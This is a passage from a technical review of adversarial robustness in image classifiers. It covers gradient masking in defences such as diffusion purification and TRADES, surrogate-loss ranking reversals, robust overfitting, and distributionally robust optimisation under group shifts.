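PixelDefend adjusts each image to make it more probable according to a generative model of ordinary images, then classifies it. The adjustment is a long optimisation, and the gradient nearly vanishes when backpropagated through it. The original evaluation relied on images crafted against the undefended classifier. When SPSA was used to attack the whole system, accuracy fell to about a tenth. Uesato and colleagues warn that the true figure may be lower, because PixelDefend's slowness limited their search and a longer one might have found more errors.

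The attack on random resizing and padding used a fresh random setting at each step, so over many steps it followed the average gradient. The original test had used 21 fixed settings, and an image that fools the model under those 21 may not fool it under the others.

The denoiser was fully differentiable, so it doesn't belong with the masked defences. The fault lay in the original test, which left out a usable gradient.

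Adversarial training held up far better than the rest. PGD, a gradient attack, reduced the network's accuracy to 47%, while SPSA, a gradient-free search, reduced it to 51% and added almost nothing to PGD's result when the two were combined. We would expect PGD to be the stronger attack if the network's gradients are informative. Uesato and colleagues call the evidence "far from conclusive", and it concerns one network trained with a multi-step attack.

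### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification uses the same idea as PixelDefend, with stronger generative models. It adds random noise to an image, uses a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into realistic images) to remove the noise in many small steps, and passes the result to a classifier. The best-known version, DiffPure (2022), combines two of the obstacles in the table, a long computation and randomness. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against DiffPure to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness.

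The full gradient exists, but computing it the usual way requires keeping every intermediate result in memory. DiffPure's developers therefore used an approximation called the adjoint method. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) instead differentiated directly through a shortened version of the process, with steps five times as large, which cut the number of denoising steps on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 20 under the usual pixel limit. Others used gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed. According to *ADBM* (2024), later work showed that the adjoint method was flawed, and even the re-tests were insufficient. For instance, the shortened process doesn't give the full gradient of the real one.

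Randomness adds another problem, because a model can classify the same altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it misclassifies the image 30% of the time, a tester who runs it once will probably count it as robust, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 97% chance of at least one error. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients with checkpointing and averaged them over the randomness. It also used PGD rather than AutoAttack, partly because AutoAttack's version for randomised models had sometimes proved weaker than its standard one.

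The most recent result is worse for diffusion purification. According to *AUTO-ART*, Talluri's (2026) review of robustness testing, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that the method's robustness collapses once the tester computes the gradients correctly and samples the randomness properly. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this. The account is second-hand, but it agrees with the direction of the earlier re-tests. A purifier can look robust even if its designers did not hide gradients on purpose, because a system that is long and random enough will defeat a convenient attack by itself.

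### Logit pairing

A training penalty can have the same effect without any extra component. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added a term to adversarial training that penalises the difference between a model's logits for an image and for its attacked version. They reported 27.9% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, up from a previous best of 1.5%. They also found that pairing the logits of unaltered images only was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

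The penalty is small when no permitted change affects the logits much, but also when such a change exists and the attack fails to find it. It therefore rewards gradient masking as much as robustness.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that two of the methods masked gradients. These were the pairing of unaltered images and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. Both roughened the loss surface around each image, so PGD with default settings failed even though the models were not robust. To find the errors, Mosbach and colleagues had to search over PGD's settings and restart it many times. They criticised adversarial logit pairing less, judging its models not drastically better than those from adversarial training alone. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a separate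 study in which PGD defeated adversarial logit pairing when run for enough steps. That study found a bumpier loss surface than in the comparison models, with small gradients near the starting point.

These results also limit how reassuring a ten-step or twenty-step PGD score can be. Extra steps add little when the loss surface is smooth, as with the adversarially trained networks, but when it is rough, the score can be due mainly to the default settings.

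### Masking by accident in TRADES

Logit pairing fell out of use, but a similar penalty survives in TRADES, a standard training method and a common baseline. TRADES minimises

$$\text{cross-entropy}(f(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for the image and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output for the altered image departs from it. The weight $\beta$ sets how much robustness counts against ordinary accuracy. As in logit pairing, the second term compares two outputs with each other and doesn't involve the label.

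Li and colleagues trained networks with TRADES on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed. Most attacks in the table below use gradients, but Square Attack, one of the four in AutoAttack, uses only the model's outputs.

| Test | Regular run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
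| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Anyone choosing between these two networks by ten-step PGD would pick the masked one, which looks four points more robust but is about ten points less robust. It is also more accurate on unaltered images, so neither of the two most commonly reported figures would raise suspicion. APGD, a better gradient search, reveals about half of the overstatement, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reveals most of the rest. In the regular run, Square Attack and ten-step PGD give almost the same figure.

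How often masking occurred depended on the training settings. Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each setting and counted a run as masked if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With $\beta$ at 3, a learning rate of 0.1 and 256 images per training step, seven of the ten runs were masked. The count rose to ten with 128 images per step and fell to zero with 512. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 at 128 images also brought it to zero. With $\beta$ at 1, every run at every setting was masked, while with $\beta$ at 6, at most one run in ten was. The risk of masking is therefore greatest when the robustness penalty is weak, perhaps because training then pushes the model less strongly towards real robustness.

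Masking can therefore arise unintentionally. TRADES is not designed to hide gradients, yet the same code can produce a sound network or a masked one depending on the seed. This does not mean that TRADES models are generally masked. The published TRADES network for CIFAR-10 that Yu and Xu tested scored 55.21% against cross-entropy PGD and has a lowest known accuracy of 53.08%, which is a normal gap. Li and colleagues also found masking more often with CIFAR-100 than with CIFAR-10.

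Li and colleagues tracked one masked run to see how the masking began. At epoch 102 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), the gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches while that of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. Around the same time, accuracy on attacked training images rose towards accuracy on unaltered ones, and in some epochs exceeded it. In those epochs the attack was helping the model classify the images, as in the one-step example, even though TRADES uses a multi-step attack. Li and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to the perturbations of that attack and reached a state in which it is hard to change the logits with gradient methods.

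Some runs recovered without intervention, which the researchers call self-healing. In these runs, accuracy on unaltered training images dipped slightly in the same epoch that the attack began to converge again. This suggested a repair in which the program measures how well the attack has converged during training and adds random noise to the images whenever the measurement passes a threshold. Because masking can come and go within a single run, the choice of checkpoint can determine whether the final network is masked, and engineers often make that choice using the same ten-step PGD attack that fails against masked networks.

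## Can the model with the lower loss be the less robust one?

Yes, the model with the lower loss can be the less robust one, whether the loss is measured on unaltered images or under attack, and even if the attack finds the exact worst case for every image. In a two-class problem, the altered image with the highest cross-entropy also has the lowest margin. Suppose an "even" model has a worst-case margin of 0.2 on each of 100 test images, while an "uneven" model has a worst-case margin of 4.0 on 80 of them and −0.5 on the other 20.

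| Average under the worst permitted changes | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Hinge loss | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Negative margin | −0.20 | −3.10 |
| 0-1 loss (adversarial error) | 0% | 20% |

All three surrogate losses are lower for the uneven model, although it misclassifies 20 images and the even model misclassifies none. The uneven model's cross-entropy is close to zero on 80 images, which more than offsets the loss from its 20 narrow errors.

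The sign of the negative margin shows whether the model misclassifies a single image, but the sign of the average over many images doesn't show whether there are any errors, because a large margin on a correctly classified image can cancel an error on another. A tester who attacks with the margin loss therefore still has to count the errors.

Some errors also add more to the loss than others. Suppose two more models both have a worst-case margin of 3.0 on the images they classify correctly. One makes 30 errors, each with a margin of −0.1, and its average cross-entropy is 0.26. The other has a higher average, 0.35, even though it makes only 10 errors, because each has a margin of −3.0.

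### Losses that always rank models correctly

Le and colleagues proved that the only losses that avoid such reversals, on every dataset and for every size of threat set, are the 0-1 loss and rescaled or shifted versions of it:

$$\ell(y, s) = b_y + a\,\mathbb{1}(y, s), \qquad a > 0.$$

Here $s$ is the list of logits, $y$ is the correct label and $\mathbb{1}(y,s)$ is the 0-1 loss. The constant $b_y$ can differ between labels because the attacker cannot change a label, so $b_y$ adds the same amount to every model's risk.

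The proof starts with unaltered inputs and shows, in four steps, that any other loss gives the wrong order for some pair of models.

1. A wrong prediction must cost more than a right one with the same label. Otherwise a dataset with a single image already produces a wrong order.
2. All right predictions with the same label must cost the same. Otherwise a model can offset its errors with lower losses on images that it classifies correctly. In the first example, the uneven model's cross-entropy would stay below the even model's with up to 60 errors in 100.
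3. All wrong predictions with the same label must cost the same. Otherwise many cheap errors can cost less than a few expensive ones, as with the 30 errors and the 10.
4. The extra cost of an error must be the same for every label. If errors on cats cost less than errors on ships, a model can have a lower loss by making slightly more errors on cats and none on ships.

For attacked inputs, Le and colleagues place the images far apart and keep each model's logits constant in a region around each image. An attack that can move each image only a limited distance then leaves the logits unchanged, so the same reversals occur. The theorem also covers attackers whose budget is shared across images, who can move some images further by moving others less.

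### How bad the reversal can be

A second theorem by Le and colleagues shows that the model with the lower loss can be wrong on almost everything. The theorem applies to any loss that meets two conditions. Some right predictions must have a lower loss than every wrong prediction, and the loss of others must reach, or come arbitrarily close to, the lowest loss possible for a wrong prediction. Cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR meet both conditions.

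For each of these losses and any size of threat set, there is a dataset on which one model has no adversarial error and another has an adversarial error as close to 100% as one likes, yet the second model has the lower worst-case loss. For 99% and two classes, the construction looks like this:

1. The dataset consists of two pictures with the same label. The first carries 99% of the weight and the second 1%, and they are too far apart for the attacker to move both to the same point.
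2. The uneven model has a margin of 10 everywhere except at one point within reach of the first picture, where its margin is −0.001.
3. The even model has a margin of 0.001 everywhere.

Both models classify the unaltered pictures correctly. The attacker moves the first picture to the bad point, so the uneven model has an adversarial error of 99% and an average cross-entropy of 0.687. The even model makes no errors and has an average cross-entropy of 0.693.

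With three or more classes, a model that is wrong on every input can have a lower cross-entropy than one that is right on every input. In the earlier ten-class example, the wrong prediction had a loss of 0.71 and the correct one had a loss of 2.21, so a model that always made that error would have the lower loss.

These theorems prove that reversals exist, but they don't show how often trained networks produce them. A single reversal is enough to disqualify a loss, and the models in the proofs can be any functions, including one that fails at a single point. Training might rarely produce anything similar.

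The size of a reversal also has a limit. A model's adversarial error is at most its exact worst-case cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$, so a model with a worst-case loss of 0.07 can be at most about 10 percentage points less robust than any other model. Even the most robust model on RobustBench misclassifies about 25% of images under AutoAttack, so its worst-case loss is at least 0.17, and the limit at that loss is about 25 points. Cross-entropy is therefore a more reliable guide to robustness among models with very low worst-case losses than among those on the leaderboard.

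### Reversals among trained networks

Le and colleagues also looked for reversals among real CIFAR-10 networks. They compared a ResNet-18, the one in their comparison of attacks, with eight other networks from RobustBench. For each test image, they searched for a nearby misclassified version. They calculated the highest error rate and the highest average cross-entropy that an attacker could achieve using only the original images and the versions they had found.

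On the full test set of 10,000 images, they report a reversal for one of the eight networks, which had higher robust accuracy than the ResNet-18 but also higher cross-entropy. This happened both when each image had its own limit and under two kinds of shared budget. One reported reversal in eight comparisons is weak evidence of how often reversals happen, especially since every comparison involves the same ResNet-18.

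It is also unclear whether the reversal would hold under an exact attack. With a separate limit for each image, the ResNet-18 had 58.54% accuracy under the search, three points above AutoAttack's figure. The cross-entropy values are probably further from the true worst case than the accuracy is, because the search looks for the nearest error, where the model is only just wrong, rather than the version of the image with the highest loss. If it found no error within the limit, the only candidate left was the unaltered image.

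In a separate demonstration, the researchers picked one unaltered test image for each of the eight pairs of networks and treated it as the whole dataset. In each case, the network with the lower cross-entropy misclassified the image, while the other correctly classified the image and every altered version in its candidate set. This reversal needs at least three classes, because with two a wrong prediction always has a higher cross-entropy than a right one. The demonstration confirms that the losses of right and wrong predictions can overlap in real networks. But the researchers chose the images to show a reversal, so finding one for all eight pairs doesn't indicate how common such images are.

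### Robust overfitting

When engineers choose between saved copies of one network, the copy with the lower training loss can be the less robust one. As adversarial training continues, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling, but after a certain point the network becomes less robust on new images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) calls this robust overfitting.

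A CIFAR-10 network was trained against ten-step PGD for 200 epochs, with the learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Its error on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The same pattern appeared on three other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets.

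| Dataset | Adversarial error, best checkpoint | Adversarial error, end of training | Ordinary error, best checkpoint | Ordinary error, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, ordinary error fell slightly while adversarial error rose by 6.6 to 8.2 points, so someone checking only accuracy on unaltered images would miss the drop in robustness. The ImageNet result is less certain because Rice and colleagues obtained it by continuing to train a published network, and the network's adversarial error varied widely over the last five epochs.

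An engineer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest training loss would choose one near the end of training, well past the most robust one. After the turning point, adversarial loss and adversarial error both rise on the test images, while the loss on the training images keeps falling. This differs from the ranking reversal that Le and colleagues describe, in which loss and error rank models differently on the same data.

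Robust overfitting also differs from the collapse that one-step training can cause, in which the network learns to defeat a weak attack and a stronger attack reveals the problem even on training images. Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, and Rice and colleagues note that tests on the training images cannot detect it.

### Choosing a checkpoint

The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was early stopping. They held out 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set, attacked them during training and chose the checkpoint based on the results. For a ResNet-18, the chosen checkpoint had an adversarial test error of 46.9%. The best checkpoint of the run, which could be identified only by using the test set, had an error of 46.7%.

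A thousand images are enough to detect a drop in robustness of several percentage points, but too few to distinguish neighbouring checkpoints reliably, because an error rate near 47% on that many images has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

Other remedies worked less well without early stopping. At the end of training, the adversarial error was 48.8% with cutout, which masks a patch of each training image, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Penalties on weight size gave 53.0% and 55.2%, even at their best settings. Wider networks were more robust overall but still lost robustness late in training, as did networks trained with most of the smoother learning-rate schedules.

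The choice of checkpoint can also distort comparisons between training methods. The published adversarial error of 43.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10, which looked like a clear advance on ordinary adversarial training, came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, the error was 50.6%. They also stopped ordinary adversarial training early, using the same network design and twenty-step attack as the TRADES evaluation, and obtained 42.3%. Most or all of the apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came from stopping training early.

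The attack used to choose the checkpoint matters too, since ten-step PGD can favour a network with masked gradients. A sensible procedure counts errors instead of averaging a loss, uses images outside the training set, and includes at least one attack that doesn't rely on gradients.

### Does the wrong surrogate cause robust overfitting?

Robey and colleagues argue that standard adversarial training makes a network robust to the wrong altered images, because its attack maximises cross-entropy. They say a decline in robustness is therefore unsurprising, and they call this decline, known as robust overfitting, an artefact of the improper surrogate.

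Their alternative, BETA adversarial training, replaces PGD with BETA, their class-by-class attack on the margin. The network still trains to lower the cross-entropy on the altered image the attack returns.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with this method and three established ones: ordinary PGD training, TRADES and the related method MART. Each entry gives robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and then at the last checkpoint. The final column uses the lowest score from the five attacks in their test.

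| Training method (attack steps) | 40-step PGD | APGD | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (10) | 45.91 → 39.45 | 44.36 → 42.62 | 43.64 → 39.45 |
| TRADES (10) | 47.76 → 42.92 | 43.34 → 41.33 | 43.34 → 40.97 |
| MART (10) | 48.41 → 41.55 | 45.00 → 42.90 | 44.81 → 41.12 |
| BETA (5) | 43.94 → 42.56 | 41.44 → 41.02 | 41.44 → 41.02 |
| BETA (10) | 45.22 → 45.00 | 44.32 → 44.12 | 44.32 → 44.12 |
| BETA (20) | 49.20 → 48.70 | 45.27 → 45.25 | 45.27 → 45.25 |

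Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy against 40-step PGD falls by 6.5 points with ordinary PGD training and by 0.2 with ten-step BETA training. Against APGD, the falls are 1.7 and 0.2 points. APGD was the stronger attack at every best checkpoint, but it was weaker than PGD on the last PGD-trained checkpoint, where it left accuracy at 42.62% while PGD reduced it to 39.45%. The 1.7-point fall is therefore too small. Using the lowest score at each checkpoint gives a fairer comparison, in which accuracy falls by 4.2 points with ordinary training and 0.2 with BETA.

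The decline therefore nearly disappeared in these runs. The gain is much smaller with early stopping, since the best checkpoints differ by only 0.7 points on the lowest scores. Ten-step BETA training also needs 90 gradient computations to attack each image, compared with 10 for ordinary training.

This difference in computation also weakens the causal claim. BETA training changes the attacker's loss, but it also searches separately for each wrong class and does nine times as much work. Robey and colleagues don't report a control that gives a cross-entropy attack the same number of gradient computations, or one that uses the margin loss in a single search. The improvement could therefore come from the new loss, the class-by-class search or simply a stronger attack. The table also has no error bars, so small differences, such as the 0.7-point one, could be due to chance.

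The explanation also doesn't match the phenomenon. If a cross-entropy attack misses certain errors, it should miss them on training and test images alike. That could explain why a network is less robust than it looks, but not why its robustness keeps improving on training images while declining on new ones. The attack also maximises cross-entropy from the first epoch, including the long period in which test robustness improves. The surrogate could still contribute if it makes the network fit details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones, but Robey and colleagues don't show this.

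### Other explanations

Rice and colleagues suspected that the problem was generalisation rather than the attack's strength. In an experiment that supports this view, they added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier and found no severe robust overfitting, although the error still fluctuated a lot from epoch to epoch. Combining the extra images with early stopping gave an adversarial error of 40.2%, the only clear improvement on early stopping alone. If the wrong surrogate were enough to cause robust overfitting, more data shouldn't have helped this much.

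*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) traces robust overfitting to altered images that have become too easy. As the network grows more robust, the attack has less effect on some training images, and their loss becomes small. Robust overfitting disappeared when the researchers removed these small-loss images from training, but not when they removed large-loss images instead. This may also explain BETA's success, because a stronger attack would probably leave fewer easy images. The benefit would then come from the attack's strength, not specifically from replacing cross-entropy.

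Two other papers attribute robust overfitting to the labels. Adversarial training gives an altered image the same label as the original, with full probability on one class, even if the change has made the image more ambiguous. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats this mismatch as a hidden form of label noise and reports that training with corrected probabilities reduces robust overfitting. It also describes the overfitting as the early part of a longer curve, in which test error rises and then falls again as training continues.

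*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes that the network memorises these overconfident labels. The researchers found no robust overfitting when the permitted changes were small, which fits their account, since small changes leave an image less ambiguous than large ones do. But small changes also give a cross-entropy attack fewer errors to miss, so the result doesn't count against Robey and colleagues. The researchers also trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by adversarial loss. The rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85, which suggests that the difficulty lies largely in the images themselves. Ambiguous labels could explain this, but images can be difficult for other reasons.

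The surrogate may be one of several causes of robust overfitting. A two-class dataset would test its role more directly. With two classes, maximising cross-entropy and minimising the margin select the same altered image, and BETA needs only one search. The two training methods would then differ only in how they carry out that search. If the wrong surrogate is the cause, ordinary adversarial training on two classes should show no robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues tested only on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

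## Does minimising a worst-case loss protect against distribution shift?

Distribution shift occurs when a model is used on data from a different distribution than its training data. Minimising a worst-case loss can protect against it, but only if the engineer considers only plausible shifts and stops the network from fitting every training example perfectly. Otherwise, the result is often much the same as with ordinary training.

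Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model whose expected loss is lowest under the worst distribution in a set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

The set can contain distributions that move the inputs, as in the Wasserstein sets for which Le and colleagues proved their ranking reversals. The sets below contain only distributions that keep the same inputs and change how often each one occurs.

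### When the adversary can reweight every example

An f-divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ is from the training distribution $p$. It is the average of $f(r)$ over $p$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$ and $r = q/p$ is how many times as likely an example is under $q$ as under $p$. For example, the Pearson divergence uses $f(r) = (r-1)^2$. The adversary can choose any non-negative weights $r$ that average 1 over $p$ and keep the divergence at most $\delta$.

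Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that this adversary makes little difference to classification. Their proof for the 0-1 loss has three steps.

1. All errors cost the same, so the adversary gains nothing by weighting one error more than another. Because $f$ is convex, giving all errors one weight and all correct predictions another uses the least budget.
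2. The worst-case error therefore depends on the model only through its ordinary error rate $e$. For the Pearson divergence it is $e + \sqrt{\delta e(1-e)}$, until it reaches 100%.
3. This expression rises with $e$, so the model with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error.

With $\delta = 0.5$, an ordinary error of 10% becomes a worst-case error of 31%, and 20% becomes 48%. The errors are higher, but the models rank in the same order.

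For surrogate losses, Hu and colleagues assume that the loss is calibrated, that $f$ is differentiable, and that the model can represent any function and trains on the exact distribution. With two classes, the loss must also depend only on the margin. Under these assumptions, at least one minimiser of the worst-case surrogate loss is simply the best classifier for the original training distribution. The proof is by contradiction:

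1. Suppose an input is a cat with probability 60% and a ship with probability 40%, but the DRO model predicts "ship".
2. The model minimises a calibrated loss under the adversary's weights, so "ship" must be the likelier label after reweighting. Weights of 1.3 for ship and 0.8 for cat, for example, would give 52% and 48%.
3. Since the model predicts "ship", its loss is higher when the label is "cat". The adversary could therefore raise the expected loss by moving some weight from ship to cat.
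4. That move also brings the two weights closer together, which lowers the divergence and keeps the adversary within budget. The original weights were therefore not the worst ones, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument doesn't cover inputs that the adversary gives no weight, and a minimiser may predict something else there. So the theorem shows that at least one minimiser has this property, but not that all of them do.

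Real models can't represent every function, so DRO can give them a different decision boundary from ordinary training, though not necessarily a more robust one. For two classes, Hu and colleagues showed that any point where DRO training settles is also one where ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, the adversary's weights are proportional to $e^{L/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ depends on the budget. If $L$ is logistic loss and $\gamma = 1$, an example with margin $m$ gets a weight proportional to $1+e^{-m}$. Multiplying this by the slope of logistic loss gives $-e^{-m}$, the slope of exponential loss. Exponential loss is also calibrated, so training still aims at the original distribution, but exponential loss is more sensitive to outliers than logistic loss.

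In experiments with linear models, this form of DRO had higher ordinary error than standard training in all twelve comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. By the first theorem, its worst-case error rate should be higher too.

### Limiting the shifts to groups

The remedy Hu and colleagues propose is to divide the data into groups and let the adversary change only how common each group is. With the Pearson divergence and a small enough budget, the worst-case error becomes

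$$R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z - R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the ordinary error, $R_z$ the error in group $z$ and $p(z)$ the group's share of the data. Now the ranking can change. Suppose there are two equally common groups and $\delta = 0.5$. A model with errors of 5% and 15% has an ordinary error of 10% and a worst-case error of 13.5%. A model with an error of 11% in both groups is worse on average but better in the worst case.

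In their experiments, group-based training often reduced this worst-case error but raised the ordinary error. On the Adult dataset, with shifts in how common each class is, it cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% and raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On a satellite-image dataset, it raised the ordinary error by seven points and brought no benefit.

### Why example weights fade in large networks

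An engineer who knows how the data will shift can use importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. In a set of cat and dog images, if dogs make up 10% of the training images but 50% of the images in use, each dog image gets a weight of 5 and each cat image about 0.56. The weighted training loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss after the shift.

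When a model is too small to fit every training example, the importance weights influence which examples it gets wrong. A large network can fit them all, so it doesn't face this trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, with 17 weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most of the weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting.

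A two-group example shows how this happens. A linear model computes the score $ax_1 + bx_2$. In group A, the first feature equals the label (+1 or −1) and the second is zero. In group B, the features are swapped. The margin is therefore $a$ throughout group A and $b$ throughout group B. The engineer gives group B a total weight of 8 and group A a total of 1. If gradient descent on logistic loss starts from zero and takes small steps, the margins satisfy $a + e^a = 1 + t$ and $b + e^b = 1 + 8t$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate.

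| Training time $t$ | Margin in group A | Margin in group B | Ratio $b/a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.95 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 4.34 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 8.99 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 15.89 | 1.15 |

The model classifies every training example correctly from the first step, but training on logistic loss keeps increasing both margins. The difference between them settles at ln 8, about 2.08, so their ratio tends to 1, as it would with equal weights. Only the ratio affects predictions. When the two features of a new input disagree, the second decides the prediction at $t=1$ even if the first is four times as strong. By $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the first decides it if it is 1.15 times as strong as the second.

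When a linear model can separate the training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why weighting the examples doesn't change this limit. Giving an example a weight of 8 is the same as including it eight times, and extra copies of a point don't move the boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) extended the theory to non-linear networks, under additional assumptions, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

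The convergence is slow, so weights can still matter in a short training run. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the more extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. The effect of a weight also depends on regularisation, meaning any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect because it limits how far the margins can grow. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples from one class did change the predictions, because it changes which points constrain the boundary.

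### Worst-group accuracy

The same problem affects DRO with groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to minimise the highest average loss of any group, a method called group DRO. They evaluated the networks by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. A network can therefore do well on average by using the background to classify the bird. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, hair colour is correlated with gender, and in MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction.

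| Dataset | Regularisation | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
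| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. If the average training loss is close to zero, the loss in every group is too, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. The errors appear only on new images, because the network has memorised the few training examples of the rare group. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO doesn't help with standard regularisation. That is true for CelebA and MultiNLI, but group DRO still gained 17 points on Waterbirds.

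The strong L2 penalty was 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. It prevented a perfect fit, so the network had to make some errors. With ordinary training, those errors were in the rare groups, and worst-group accuracy fell. Group DRO spread the errors more evenly across groups and kept average accuracy above 93% on both datasets.

Fixed weights also work better with regularisation. In a separate comparison with tuned settings, Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often, which has the same purpose as weighting. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, the corresponding figures were 66.4%, 64.8% and 77.7%, so equal sampling did worse than ordinary training. Equal sampling can overemphasise a rare group that is already easy to fit, whereas group DRO shifts weight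 towards groups with a high loss.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and the loss can't be used to infer these labels once the network fits every example. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) instead applies a fixed perturbation to each training input and checks whether the prediction changes. Predictions change far more often for examples that go against the spurious correlation, presumably because the network has memorised them individually. Using these changes to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

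A model that is protected against shifts in known groups may still do poorly on data from a new source. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested nine baseline algorithms on seven datasets that each combine several sources, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art.

### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues argue that weights lose their effect because of cross-entropy, not because of large networks as such. The slope of cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so a small difference in margin can offset a fixed weight. They propose losses that fall like $1/m^\alpha$ at large margins. In the two-group example with $\alpha = 1$, the ratio $b/a$ tends to 2, the cube root of the weight, as training continues.

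Because of the cube root, the usual weights are too small. If one class has a tenth as many training examples as the other, its usual relative weight is 10, but Wang and colleagues' theorem requires a weight of about 1,000. The theorem covers linear models with two classes, many more dimensions than examples, and test data in which the classes are equally common. As the dimension and the number of examples grow, the test error of a classifier trained with the reweighted heavy-tailed loss can approach zero, while the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 12.5% if the imbalance is severe enough.

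Wang and colleagues also kept training networks after they had fitted every training image, using an imbalanced set of cat and dog images and a small subset of CelebA. Their weighted, heavier-tailed loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Early stopping improved accuracy with both losses, and the heavier-tailed loss then had a statistically significant advantage only on the cat and dog images. On that dataset, an existing loss designed for imbalanced data did 2% better than theirs after extra tuning. A heavier-tailed loss is therefore one of several solutions, and is most useful when training continues long after the network has fitted the data.

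### Does performance before a shift predict performance after it?

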